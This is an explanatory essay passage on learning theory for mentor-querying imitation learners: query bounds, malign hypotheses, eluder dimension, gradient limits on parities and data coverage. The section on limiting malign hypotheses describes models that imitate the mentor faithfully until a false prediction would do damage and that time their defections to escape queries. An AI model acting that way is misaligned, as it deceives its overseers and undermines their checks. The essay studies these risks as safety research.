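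The two groups differ in more than realizability. The realizable expert was only one short training run away from the student and presumably produced similar text. An expert with the same architecture but a different training history would be just as realizable and might be much harder to imitate. The experiment didn't include such an expert, so it cannot show whether the students failed because no parameter setting matched their expert or because training didn't find one that did.

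Misspecification did much less harm in another comparison. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from it each wrote 840 responses to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The response lengths alone imply a total variation distance of about 30% or more between the two models. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the models assign to any event.) The student's accuracy was only 5.46 percentage points lower, whereas a guarantee based on the distance would have had to allow for a drop of about 30 points or more.

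Whether misspecification matters depends on its direction, as a small example in the paper illustrates. Responses are points in a plane, and a response earns a reward if it is on or above the horizontal axis. The expert's responses scatter around (−2, 2). Students in one class can centre their responses only on the vertical axis. Online imitation moves such a student to (0, 2), the available point nearest the expert, where 97.7% of its responses earn the reward. Students in another class can centre their responses only on the diagonal through (0, 0) and (2, 2). Online imitation moves these students to (0, 0), again the nearest available point, where half their responses fail. At (2, 2), 97.7% would earn the reward, but imitation doesn't move students there because that point is further from the expert.

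Zhang, Gai and colleagues prove that online imitation works if the expert's scores follow the reward, or differ from it only in ways that make little difference among the student's best options. They tested this with two 7-billion-parameter experts and the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's AIME accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it to 27.1%. The estimated error bound was smaller for Skywork, as the theory predicts. But calculating the bound requires knowing which answers are correct, so designers could not use it to choose an expert for a task whose outcomes they can't yet score.

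The benign results also concern average accuracy on problems where errors do no damage, so they don't rule out rare disasters. Online imitation corrects the student only after it responds, but the robot needs the porter's answer before it reaches the stairs.

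## What a larger model class costs in requests for help

Designers can guarantee realizability by making the model class large enough, at least when there are finitely many situations. Suppose the robot must predict whether the porter would drive on, and 20 yes-or-no features describe any situation it can meet. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations, and the class of all functions from situations to answers has 2^1,048,576 members. If the porter always answers the same situation in the same way, one of those functions must be the porter's policy.

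But a learner that must never be wrong then has to ask about every situation because, like the robot that considered every possible floor map, it can't infer the next answer from the earlier ones.

A smaller class can require far fewer queries. Suppose the designers know that the porter's rule is a *parity*, meaning the porter drives on if an odd number of certain features are present, but they don't know which features count. There are 1,048,576 such rules. Twenty queries are enough to identify the right one, because each query on which the remaining rules disagree eliminates exactly half of them.

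Suppose the designers worry about exceptions. For each rule and each situation, they add a copy of the rule that gives the opposite answer in that one situation, much like Cohen and Hutter's disaster copies. The true rule is still a parity, which the original class already contained. But whenever a new situation comes up, the true rule's copy for that situation has matched every earlier answer, so the learner has to query, and the number of queries rises from 20 to 1,048,576.

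### How queries grow as prior weight shrinks

A Bayesian learner can give the added hypotheses very little prior weight. A small prior weight w on the truth does little harm to prediction, because the extra loss grows only with ln(1/w). But in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in which the number of queries grows faster than ln(1/w).

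Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses about the mentor, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On all but one of the decisions, a different bad hypothesis disagrees with the others, which are right. On the remaining decision, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction and only the correct one disagrees. Every decision has one dissenter, so the learner cannot tell beforehand which decision is the dangerous exception and has to query the mentor each time. An ordinary query eliminates only one hypothesis, so with 1,000 hypotheses the learner may need 999 queries, compared with a logarithm, ln 1,000, of about 7.

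A learner that always followed the majority would make only one mistake in this example, but that mistake would be catastrophic. The logarithmic bound for prediction doesn't help here because it allows a few mistakes. Christiano estimated that the correct model of a human mentor probably has a prior weight w below 2^(−10¹⁴), so a query count that scales with 1/w would be far too large to be practical.

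The bound that Cohen and colleagues prove on their imitation learner's requests for help grows at least with the fourth power of 1/w, because it contains the factors α⁻³ and 1/w, and α has to be smaller than w. If a class of equally weighted models becomes ten times larger, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible. They compare their learner to one that always uses the most probable hypothesis, and that learner's errors can also grow with 1/w.

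Their travel agency example was far from this worst case, since the learner made only about one query for every thousand models. Each recommendation tested four features at once, so it counted against every model that was wrong about any of them. Christiano's hypotheses, by contrast, are hard to eliminate because each one is so rarely wrong.

### Limiting the weight of malign hypotheses

Kosoy responded to Christiano with a sketch of an algorithm that would need fewer requests for help. It singles out *malign* hypotheses, which predict the mentor correctly until a wrong prediction would do serious damage. The argument assumes that the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the truth has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis whose weight is below δ.

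In the simplest version, the mentor is deterministic and chooses between two actions. At each step, the learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. If one action leads by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action, the learner takes the leading one. Otherwise it queries the mentor. When the lead exceeds ε, removing the malign hypotheses would not change which action leads, and Kosoy assumes that following the remaining hypotheses is safe.

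When the learner does query, the two sides are within ε of each other. As long as the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, each answer therefore removes about half of it, so this phase takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. By then the surviving weight is roughly ε. Since each hypothesis weighs at least δ, there are only about ε/δ of them left, and every further query removes at least one. The total is roughly

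log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

For example, if the true hypothesis has weight at least one in a million and the malign hypotheses together have weight at most one in a thousand, the learner needs about 1,010 queries instead of up to a million. In Christiano's example with 1,000 hypotheses, all the wrong ones are malign, so ε/δ is 999 and the algorithm saves no queries.

This means some enlargements of the class require far fewer extra requests for help than others. Adding harmless hypotheses reduces the weight of the truth and the malign hypotheses in equal proportion, so ε/δ stays the same, while adding malign hypotheses raises it. However, Kosoy's safety assumption is questionable. Kosoy pointed out elsewhere in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

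Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the question for deterministic mentors. For mentors who act partly at random, Christiano expected the number of requests to grow with the square of ε/δ, since a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities only slightly. Christiano worried more that the ratio itself might well be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. If models of the mentor are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the correct one needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. Such a learner might also have to run about ε/δ hypotheses at once, whereas Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time.

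Cohen expected far fewer queries in practice, because most wrong models are wrong about ordinary things. Cohen guessed that if the learner's first observation were a paragraph of Cohen's comment, it would rule out at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth. While observations keep eliminating models at this rate, the number of queries grows only logarithmically. After that, the truth's share of the posterior should be close to its weight relative to the malign models, which is far above 2^(−10¹⁴).

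Cohen also doubted that malign models would make their errors one at a time. A malign model here contains a simulated agent with its own goals, which chooses when to make a false prediction. Some moments offer much more influence than others, so many models should choose the same ones, and a single query would then expose them all. Spreading the errors out would reduce the mentor's availability, but the models that erred first would gain nothing from it. Christiano replied that a popular moment is a poor choice because the learner is almost certain to query then. If there are two billion competent malign models and the learner can make at most a billion queries, at least one of the two billion best opportunities has at most a 50% chance of triggering a query.

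Cohen also thought the correct model was probably shorter than a malign one, since a malign model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano disagreed, answering that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it.

Neither Christiano nor Cohen proved anything about the ratio. Christiano wanted a theorem about the logarithmic phase, and Cohen conceded that it might be hard to formalize except by stating the informal argument as an assumption. So the sketch replaces one unknown, the prior weight of the truth, with another, the ratio, which could be small or astronomically large.

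### What pretraining can do

Cohen and Hutter suggested an opening period of mentor-led action, which would complete the logarithmic phase before the agent acts on its own. Cohen and colleagues explain that its success depends on how many models disagree with the mentor at each step. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single demonstration nearly doubles the weight of the truth, and about 20 such demonstrations can raise that weight from one in a million to nearly 1. If only one model disagrees at each step, 1,000 demonstrations raise it from one in 1,000,000 to one in 999,000. Malign hypotheses fall under the second case because they agree with the mentor until a disagreement would matter.

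For a neural agent, pretraining on existing data could play the same role without taking up the mentor's time. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to language models trained further on tasks with checkable answers. Its prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and a description has to cover only the change from the pretrained model. Suppose each bit of description halves a policy's weight. If a policy takes a billion bits to describe from scratch but only 1,000 as a change to the pretrained model, pretraining raises its weight from 2^(−10⁹) to 2^(−1,000).

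This reduces a bound that depends on the logarithm by a factor of a million, but a query bound that scales with 1/w would still allow about 10³⁰¹ queries. That bound would fall to a million queries only if the policy were within about 20 bits of the pretrained model.

Pretraining also doesn't change the relative probability of two hypotheses if they assign the same probability to everything in the pretraining data. For example, it won't make a model with a staircase in the corridor more probable relative to a model without one unless the data contain evidence about such staircases. Text about other buildings could provide some evidence, for instance by linking handrails to stairs.

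### Measuring the size of a class of networks

The parities show that the number of hypotheses is a poor guide to the number of queries. The number of parameters is a poor guide too. Learning theorists use several other measures. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. It determines roughly how many independent random examples a learner needs. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing the inputs one at a time, when the truth is in the class.

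The *eluder dimension* is closer to a count of queries. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) defines a version for yes-or-no functions. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some function in the class agrees with the true function on all the earlier inputs but not on that one. If the answers contain no noise and the learner queries whenever the functions that fit all the answers so far disagree, this length equals the largest number of queries it can need.

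The measures can differ enormously, even for simple classes on the same 1,048,576 inputs.

| Class | Functions | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| At most one dangerous input | 1,048,577 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Every input from some point on is dangerous | 1,048,577 | 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
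| Parities | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The third class describes a very long corridor that is level up to an unknown square, where stairs begin. A robot that drives forward one square at a time has to ask before entering each one, because the stairs could start there. If it could ask about the squares in any order, it could halve the remaining range with each query and find the stairs in about 20 queries.

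A network with 1.65 million 32-bit parameters, like the Inception network that fitted random labels, can compute at most 2^(53 million) functions, so its VC and Littlestone dimensions are at most about 53 million. But the eluder dimension can be far larger than the number of parameters, as Li, Foster and colleagues prove for a single ReLU unit.

Suppose the unit has d inputs, the true function is 0 everywhere, and the learner can check a large set of input directions, no two of which are very close together. For each direction, some setting of the unit's weights outputs ε for that direction and 0 for all the others. However many of these directions the learner has checked, it still cannot rule out an output of ε for the next. With weights of total length at most 2, the set can contain at least (1/(2ε))^(d/2) directions. For 20 inputs and an ε of 0.05, that is ten billion, although the unit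 has only 21 parameters. Keeping the weights small, a common way to limit a network's complexity, does not prevent this. For linear functions, the eluder dimension grows only in proportion to d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved a similar result in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also showed that if the reward is 0 except in a small region around an unknown direction, every algorithm needs exponentially many trials to find the best action.

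Another of their theorems isolates the effect of a larger class. The true reward is a linear function of the action, and an agent that considered only linear functions could learn it in d trials. The agent instead considers two-layer networks, a class that also contains the truth. It always tries the action with the highest reward that any surviving hypothesis allows. Some surviving network always predicts a spike in reward in a direction the agent hasn't tried, so the agent keeps testing new directions for exponentially many trials. A pessimistic agent would have to stay with familiar actions or query, since any untried direction could contain a dip.

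Neural agents can sometimes do better than these worst cases suggest. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the eluder dimension can be overly pessimistic, and that a different algorithm can do better for a class built from a single ReLU unit. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) presents an algorithm for one-layer ReLU networks whose total lost reward over T steps grows only about as fast as √T, though such a bound can hide large constants. But these algorithms can take some bad actions while they search for good ones, which an agent that relies on a mentor to avoid disasters can't do safely.

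### Compression and effective complexity

Defenders of large networks can object that all these dimensions describe what a network could compute, while trained networks compute something much simpler. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds based on measures such as the VC dimension are often *vacuous* for modern networks, meaning they guarantee nothing useful. Yet these networks do well on new data, so the measures must leave out something that affects how well networks generalize.

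*PAC-Bayes bounds* and related compression bounds measure complexity differently. In a simple version, a learner fixes a prior P over hypotheses before seeing m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance that the bound fails, the loss of any hypothesis h on new data exceeds its training loss by at most

Δ · √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where Δ is the range of the loss. If the prior favours hypotheses that compress well, ln(1/P(h)) is about the length of the compressed model in nats. The number of parameters doesn't appear. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that the file size of a stored model is enough to calculate an informative bound.

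Such bounds have improved quickly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces them from a 2017 result by Dziugaite and Roy to language models as large as LLaMA 2. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits of storage per parameter. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the bound limits the loss on new tokens to at most 1.8 nats more. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats.

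In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) compress models much further by describing how to train them. A student model generates candidate training examples from its own predictions, and a teacher model selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone who has the untrained student and the list of selections can repeat the training exactly. The list is short because a selection takes bits only to the extent that the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. For language models trained with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the list takes about 1 bit per parameter, and the resulting bounds are the strongest so far for models with a billion parameters.

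They also found that larger models compress to smaller sizes than small models with the same loss, even when the larger models have a hundred times as many parameters. Ensembles showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that adding parameters does not have to lower the prior weight of a good predictor, and can even raise it. The measurement applies to the student, which imitates the teacher closely but not perfectly.

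However, these figures are logarithms of prior weights. At 1 bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model has a prior weight w of about 2^(−10⁹). Spread over 20 billion training tokens, the logarithm is only 0.035 nats per token, which is why the bounds on average loss work so well. But a query bound that scales with 1/w would allow about 2^(10⁹) queries. Even for a model compressed to 100 bits, 1/w would be about 10³⁰.

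A short description also doesn't keep a hypothesis from being wrong at a critical moment. In the class of parities with exceptions, the rule takes 20 bits to specify and the situation where the exception applies takes another 20, so every hypothesis fits into about 40 bits. After about 3,200 random examples, we can be 99% confident that any hypothesis matching all of them is wrong in at most 1% of situations. But the learner still needs all 1,048,576 queries to be certain of never making a mistake.

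A learner can avoid most of these queries by using a simplicity prior. If each bit in a rule's description halves its weight, a rule with an exception starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same rule without one. A learner with a less cautious cutoff can then discard every rule with an exception and need only about 20 queries, but if the true rule has an exception, the learner will act on the wrong answer there without asking.

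## What gradient training can and cannot find

Even if a network can represent the porter's true rule, gradient descent may not find it. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) notes that finding the best-fitting parameters is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, and even when such a network produced the data. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and training often succeeds. The parity rules from the 20-feature example show more precisely where training fails.

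### Why the gradient misses a parity

Suppose the porter's rule is again a parity, this time over an unknown subset of 30 features. Each example gives a linear equation, so forty random examples identify the subset with about 99.9% probability, and Gaussian elimination can find it.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with one hidden layer on the same kind of problem. For d features they used 10d ReLU units, enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 features the networks did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

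To see why, write the porter's answer h(x) as +1 or −1 and let p(x) be the network's prediction. With a squared loss, the gradient is the average over all situations x of

(p(x) − h(x)) · ∇p(x),

where ∇p(x) lists how the prediction would change with each parameter. The target appears only in the average of h(x)∇p(x), which measures how strongly each entry of ∇p correlates with the porter's rule. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all situations, so they are uncorrelated, and a function's squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to its own average square. If G² is the average squared length of ∇p, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has an average squared length of only G²/2^d.

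With 30 features, the part of the gradient that depends on the target parity is typically about G/32,768 in length. An average over n random examples has a sampling error of around G/√n, so reducing the error to that size would require about a billion examples per step, roughly as many as there are possible situations.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove in general that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G² divided by the number of uncorrelated targets. The bound holds for every architecture. A larger network may have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially with the number of features to offset the division by 2^d.

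Learning theorists knew a related result from the *statistical query* model. A learner in this model can't see individual examples. It can only query averages, such as how often the porter drives on when there is a handrail, and each answer may be off by a small tolerance. No such learner can find a random parity efficiently. A gradient is a list of averages, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is also a statistical query learner. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) adds the caveat that a tiny variance doesn't by itself prove that training on single examples must fail, because the gradients on individual examples can contain enough information to reconstruct the parity.

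Porters rarely decide by parity, and the result does not apply to rules that correlate with something simple. If handrails usually make the porter stop, gradient training finds that pattern immediately. Parities of a few features are also much easier to learn than parities of many. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture, proved under some assumptions, that a standard network needs at least on the order of d^(k−1) steps to learn a parity of k out of d features. For 30 features, this is 900 steps when k is 3 and about 5 × 10²⁰ when k is 15.

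The same difficulty arises outside parity. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) extends the variance bound to targets that are only nearly independent of one another. One example is learning with errors, the problem behind recent encryption standards, where each output is a sum of the inputs with secret weights, plus a little noise, modulo some number. For sizes in practical use, the variance bound is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The bound is far looser when the inputs take only small values, and Takhanov's experiments confirm that the gradient can then contain some information about the secret weights. So whether gradient descent can find a given truth may depend on which inputs the training data include.

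### Networks built to run a learning algorithm

A theorem in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) seems to contradict all this. If any efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions, such as parities, from a reasonable number of examples, then gradient descent on a neural network of reasonable size can learn it about as well.

The theorem applies to stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, starting from a specially constructed network. Its initial weights encode a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Each update records information about the latest example in the weights, and the network uses it to carry out the next part of the algorithm. The initial weights don't depend on which parity is the target, and the construction tolerates some noise.

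Averaging over many examples removes this possibility. Abbe and Sandon also prove that, for large enough d, no network of reasonable size learns a random parity by noisy full gradient descent in fewer than 2^(d/10) steps. Their proof assumes that each update contains a tiny amount of noise and that the step sizes and gradients stay within generous limits. With d = 1,000 features, the bound is about 10³⁰ steps, and the result holds even with a noise variance of 10⁻³⁰.

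Most training uses batches of intermediate size. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues found that what such training can learn depends on how precisely the computer calculates the gradient. If it rounds every entry to a multiple of 0.001, a suitably designed network trained on batches of fewer than 125 examples can still extract individual examples from the averages and imitate any sample-based learner. With the same rounding but batches much larger than a million times the logarithm of the input size, training can learn no more than a statistical query learner can.

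Neither positive result describes ordinary training, which starts from random weights. Someone who could write the required initial weights would already have the learning algorithm and could run it directly. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with their construction. They also show that random noise in the initial weights and in each update can make training on one example at a time fail to learn parities when the steps are small and the loss is not too sensitive to the weights. Their positive theorem rules out a general proof that gradient descent can't learn what other efficient methods can, but it gives designers no reason to expect that a network they haven't programmed this way will find the true model.

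### What very wide networks are guaranteed to do

For ordinary random weights, the best-known positive theory explains how extremely wide networks can fit random labels, a behavior that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues observed in neural networks in 2016.

Take n training examples, and for each pair (i, j) multiply the gradients of the two predictions together as a dot product. The result, K(i, j), measures how much a small step that corrects the prediction for example j also changes the prediction for example i. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named this function the *neural tangent kernel* in 2018. If e is the list of current errors and the steps are very small, the errors change at the rate

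de/dt = −K e.

In a wide enough network, a large change in the output requires only a tiny change in each parameter, so K stays almost constant during training. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is a positive number λ, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), so the training loss goes to zero. The argument holds for any labels, even random ones.

It also gives the trained network's prediction for a new input, which is the initial, random prediction plus a weighted sum of the kernel's values between that input and each training example. Training on hall records therefore changes the network's predictions about the corridor only through the kernel's values between corridor inputs and hall records. If those values are all zero, training leaves the corridor predictions unchanged.

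The wide network can fit every training example of a parity function and still do hardly better than guessing on new ones. Apart from its initial prediction, whatever it learns from n examples is a combination of n functions that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Because the 2^d parities of d features are uncorrelated, n such functions can account for at most a fraction n/2^d of a parity's variation, averaged over all the parities. With 30 features and a million examples, that is less than 0.1%.

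Networks of practical width can escape this limit because their internal features change during training. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives a small example where the features have to change. The task is to decide whether a particular symbol occurs anywhere in a sequence, such as an alarm in an event log. A transformer with one attention head can approximate this rule to any desired accuracy, but if the attention stays fixed and only the output layer learns, it fails for at least one choice of symbol. With d possible symbols, d fixed heads are enough if each attends to a different symbol, but a small multiple of √d heads is not, at least when the output weights are of moderate size.

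The order of training matters too, even when the model class stays the same and contains the truth. If all the output weights are equal, the output doesn't depend on where the attention goes, so the attention receives no gradient. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one step on the attention followed by full training of the output layer fails for some symbols, whatever the initial output weights. Training succeeds when it starts with one step on the output layer, then takes one on the attention, and then fully trains the output layer. When they trained both layers together, the output layer also learned first.

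### Teaching the steps as well as the answer

Intermediate answers can make a parity easy to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) splits a parity of k features into a tree of two-feature parities. For eight features, the transformer computes the parity of each of four pairs, combines those four results into two, and combines the two into one. The training loss includes the error on all seven results, and during training the transformer receives the correct earlier results before it computes the next one.

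This makes the search much smaller. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 features out of 64, but only 2,016 ways to choose the first pair. The gradient for each small step therefore contains a usable signal, and Kim and Suzuki prove that a single update can be enough.

They also trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples with 64 features. A transformer trained only on the final answer to a 32-feature parity made no progress, and stacking several layers did not help. Another transformer had to generate its own intermediate results during training, with the loss still measuring the errors in them. It improved on the early steps, but its errors accumulated and its final answers were never more accurate than guessing. Supplying the correct earlier results solved the problem, as did a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced informative results.

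Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar difference with images. Each input was a set of images, each showing a sloping line, and the target was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. When the sets were large enough, networks trained with only the parity failed to learn it in 20,000 steps, while networks also given the slope of each line learned it in 2,500.

For the robot, this suggests asking the porter for reasons as well as decisions. An answer like "There is a handrail, so there are stairs, so wait" gives the network targets for the intermediate steps, not only for the decision to wait. The porter must know a useful way to break the decision into steps and must report those steps accurately. Neither follows from the porter's policy being in the model class.

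More recent work examines whether the steps have to remain visible. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to write out their steps computed parities perfectly at every length tested from 8 to 256. When the experimenters erased the written steps, accuracy fell to 49–51%. Transformers that wrote no steps but were trained on more targets than just the final answer solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a curriculum that gradually replaces the written steps with blank tokens, so the transformer has to do the computation internally.

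Partial help can also be enough for training to succeed. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a task made of many linked parities on which supervised training followed by standard reinforcement learning fails. The paper's method, which reveals part of a worked solution and leaves the model to complete the rest, succeeds.

### How much of parameter space computes the truth

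Much of the theory of transformers concerns what they can express, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes this theory as "largely detached from learnability". One way to connect expressivity to learnability is to ask how much of the parameter space computes a given function. The answer also helps show whether a prior over parameters gives that function any probability.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study this using *sensitivity*, the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the answer. Changing any bit changes the answer to a full parity, so every input has the highest possible sensitivity. They prove that almost every transformer has zero sensitivity on many inputs once the inputs are long enough. The parameter settings that compute parity on long inputs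 with a fixed margin of confidence therefore have zero total volume.

A prior that spreads probability smoothly over the parameters gives such a region zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. So even when a network can represent parity, parity can fail the part of realizability that requires positive prior probability. Kövér and colleagues prove this for random parameters, not for parameters found by gradient descent, although transformers they trained on parity also failed to learn it.

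The theorem has limited practical relevance because it doesn't specify how long an input must be for the result to hold. It also applies to the function that copies the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

They also show that when a transformer's layer normalization includes the usual small constant to avoid dividing by zero, changing one earlier symbol in an input of length N changes the final output by at most C/N, where C does not depend on N. Cohen and Hutter's disaster copies have to predict zero reward after a single event, however long the history, and no single transformer of this kind can do that at every length with a fixed margin. But with 12 layers and a stabilizing constant of 10⁻⁵, C contains a factor of about 10⁶⁰, so the bound is unlikely to rule out such predictions at the lengths a real agent would encounter.

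Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, bound the error on new inputs instead. For parity, their bound grows in proportion to the number of features if the transformer writes out its steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. They assume that training finds a solution whose parameters are no larger than those of a transformer they construct by hand, and whose loss is no more sensitive to changes in its parameters. The learned solutions they measured met this condition comfortably. But in one example, where each input consists of 20 yes-or-no values, the fully proved version of the bound needs about two billion examples to guarantee anything, and only about a million different inputs exist. A version that replaces one term with a measured value needs 8,192 examples.

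### Agents that become worse at learning

All these results describe training toward a fixed target. An agent's targets change as it discovers new rewards and revises its estimates of how good each situation is, and this can make its network less able to learn.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, use *capacity loss* to mean a decline in a network's ability to learn new functions quickly. They measure it by giving a partly trained network a new target function and a fixed amount of further training, then recording the remaining error. A network can lose capacity in this sense without losing any parameters.

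Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how well gradient descent can train them. Suppose both predict zero harm everywhere. In one, the final weights are all zero but the hidden units still respond to the input, so gradient descent can quickly change the prediction. In the other, every ReLU unit outputs zero for every input the robot encounters. The gradient with respect to every weight is then zero, so the network can't learn to tell a staircase from a level floor.

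Lyle and colleagues first tested the effect on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained each network on 30 target functions in succession, using the outputs of freshly initialized networks as targets. Small networks became steadily worse at fitting new targets, while networks with around a million parameters became better, which supports the argument for overparameterization.

They then tested networks from three kinds of agent at different points in training on Atari games. In most games, networks from later in training were modestly worse at fitting random targets. In games with sparse rewards, some agents' internal features collapsed until the final layer could hardly distinguish one game state from another. In the harder games, agents with collapsed features scored on average less than half as well as people.

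Their remedy, InFeR, adds extra outputs to the network and trains them to keep their initial values. This preserves some of the initial features, and it considerably improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) also proposes distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the trained agent. This is meant to counter the memorization that early, unstructured targets can cause. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) instead reinitialize a small share of little-used units throughout training.

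Capacity loss could be a particular problem for an agent that queries a mentor. In the idealized designs, the agent queries less often over time, but Bayes' rule works as well on the millionth answer as on the first. A robot that has delivered 100,000 parcels without incident has trained its harm predictor almost entirely on zeros, much like an agent in a game with very sparse rewards. If the predictor's features have collapsed, the porter's first warning about a staircase may change its predictions too slowly, or change them for level floors as well.

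## What the data leave open and how training fills it in

Suppose the robot describes each situation by ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible situations, and the porter has said whether to drive on in 900 of them. A function that fits these answers can still give either answer in each of the other 124 situations, so 2¹²⁴ functions, or about 2 × 10³⁷, fit perfectly. A larger network may have more parameter settings that produce each of these functions, but the functions all still fit the porter's answers equally well.

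If training picked one of the functions at random, the robot would be wrong in about 62 situations, all outside the porter's 900. Its error rate would be about 6% if it met all 1,024 situations equally often, and 50% if it met only the unlabelled ones. So even when training fits the data perfectly, the error rate depends on how often the robot meets unlabelled situations and on which function training picks.

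### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is the extent to which training data include the situations and actions that matter in deployment. Researchers measure it most carefully in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions itself. For each combination of situation and action, they divide how often a policy would produce it by how often it occurs in the data. The largest ratio is the *concentrability coefficient*, C. A function's average squared error under the policy is at most C times its average squared error on the data (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

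Suppose 0.1% of the robot's records come from the corridor, and a new policy would spend half its time there. C is then 500, so an average squared error of 0.0001 on the records could become 0.05 in deployment. If all the records come from the hall, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error in deployment.

C depends heavily on what counts as a situation. Suppose the records come from a robot that chose between two actions by coin flip for 20 steps. If the past doesn't affect what happens next, the data only need to cover each action in the present situation, and C is 2. If the whole history matters, the data need to cover each sequence of 20 actions, which has a probability of one in 1,048,576, so C is about a million. Cohen and Hutter's agent allows its environment to depend on the whole history, so it is in the unfavourable case. Suwandi also defines coverage over full histories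 for agents of this kind.

A restricted model class can make up for gaps in the data. Jiang and Xie show that if the true function is a weighted sum of known features, the records need to cover only the directions in feature space that the policy uses. Records from halls with enough variety in doors, lighting and handrails could then cover a corridor the robot has never entered. But this version of the coefficient is a maximum over all functions in the class, so adding functions can raise it but never lower it, and a very flexible network may lose the benefit.

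### When coverage and realizability are not enough

Supervised learning needs little more than realizability and good coverage. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Chen and Jiang conjectured that these two conditions are not enough for an agent that learns the value of its actions from recorded data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

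In a simplified version of their example, the robot chooses once between a familiar route worth 3/8 and a lift. The lift opens onto a random room from a hidden set, where the robot either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0). Rooms outside the hidden set lead either to failure or to a third ending, whose reward isn't in the records.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms in the hidden set | 1/2 | 1/4 |
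| Chance of success from a room in the set | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third ending from any other room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Successes in records from all rooms | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third endings in records from all rooms | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The lift is worth 1/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the robot should take it only in the second. But records that sample all the rooms evenly have the same overall frequencies in both cases. The robot can tell the cases apart only if it has several records from the same room, and in a building with enough rooms, almost no room has more than one record.

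The robot considers only two value functions, one for each case, and one of them is exactly right. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16. Even so, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of situations, which is enormous if every distinct camera image counts as one.

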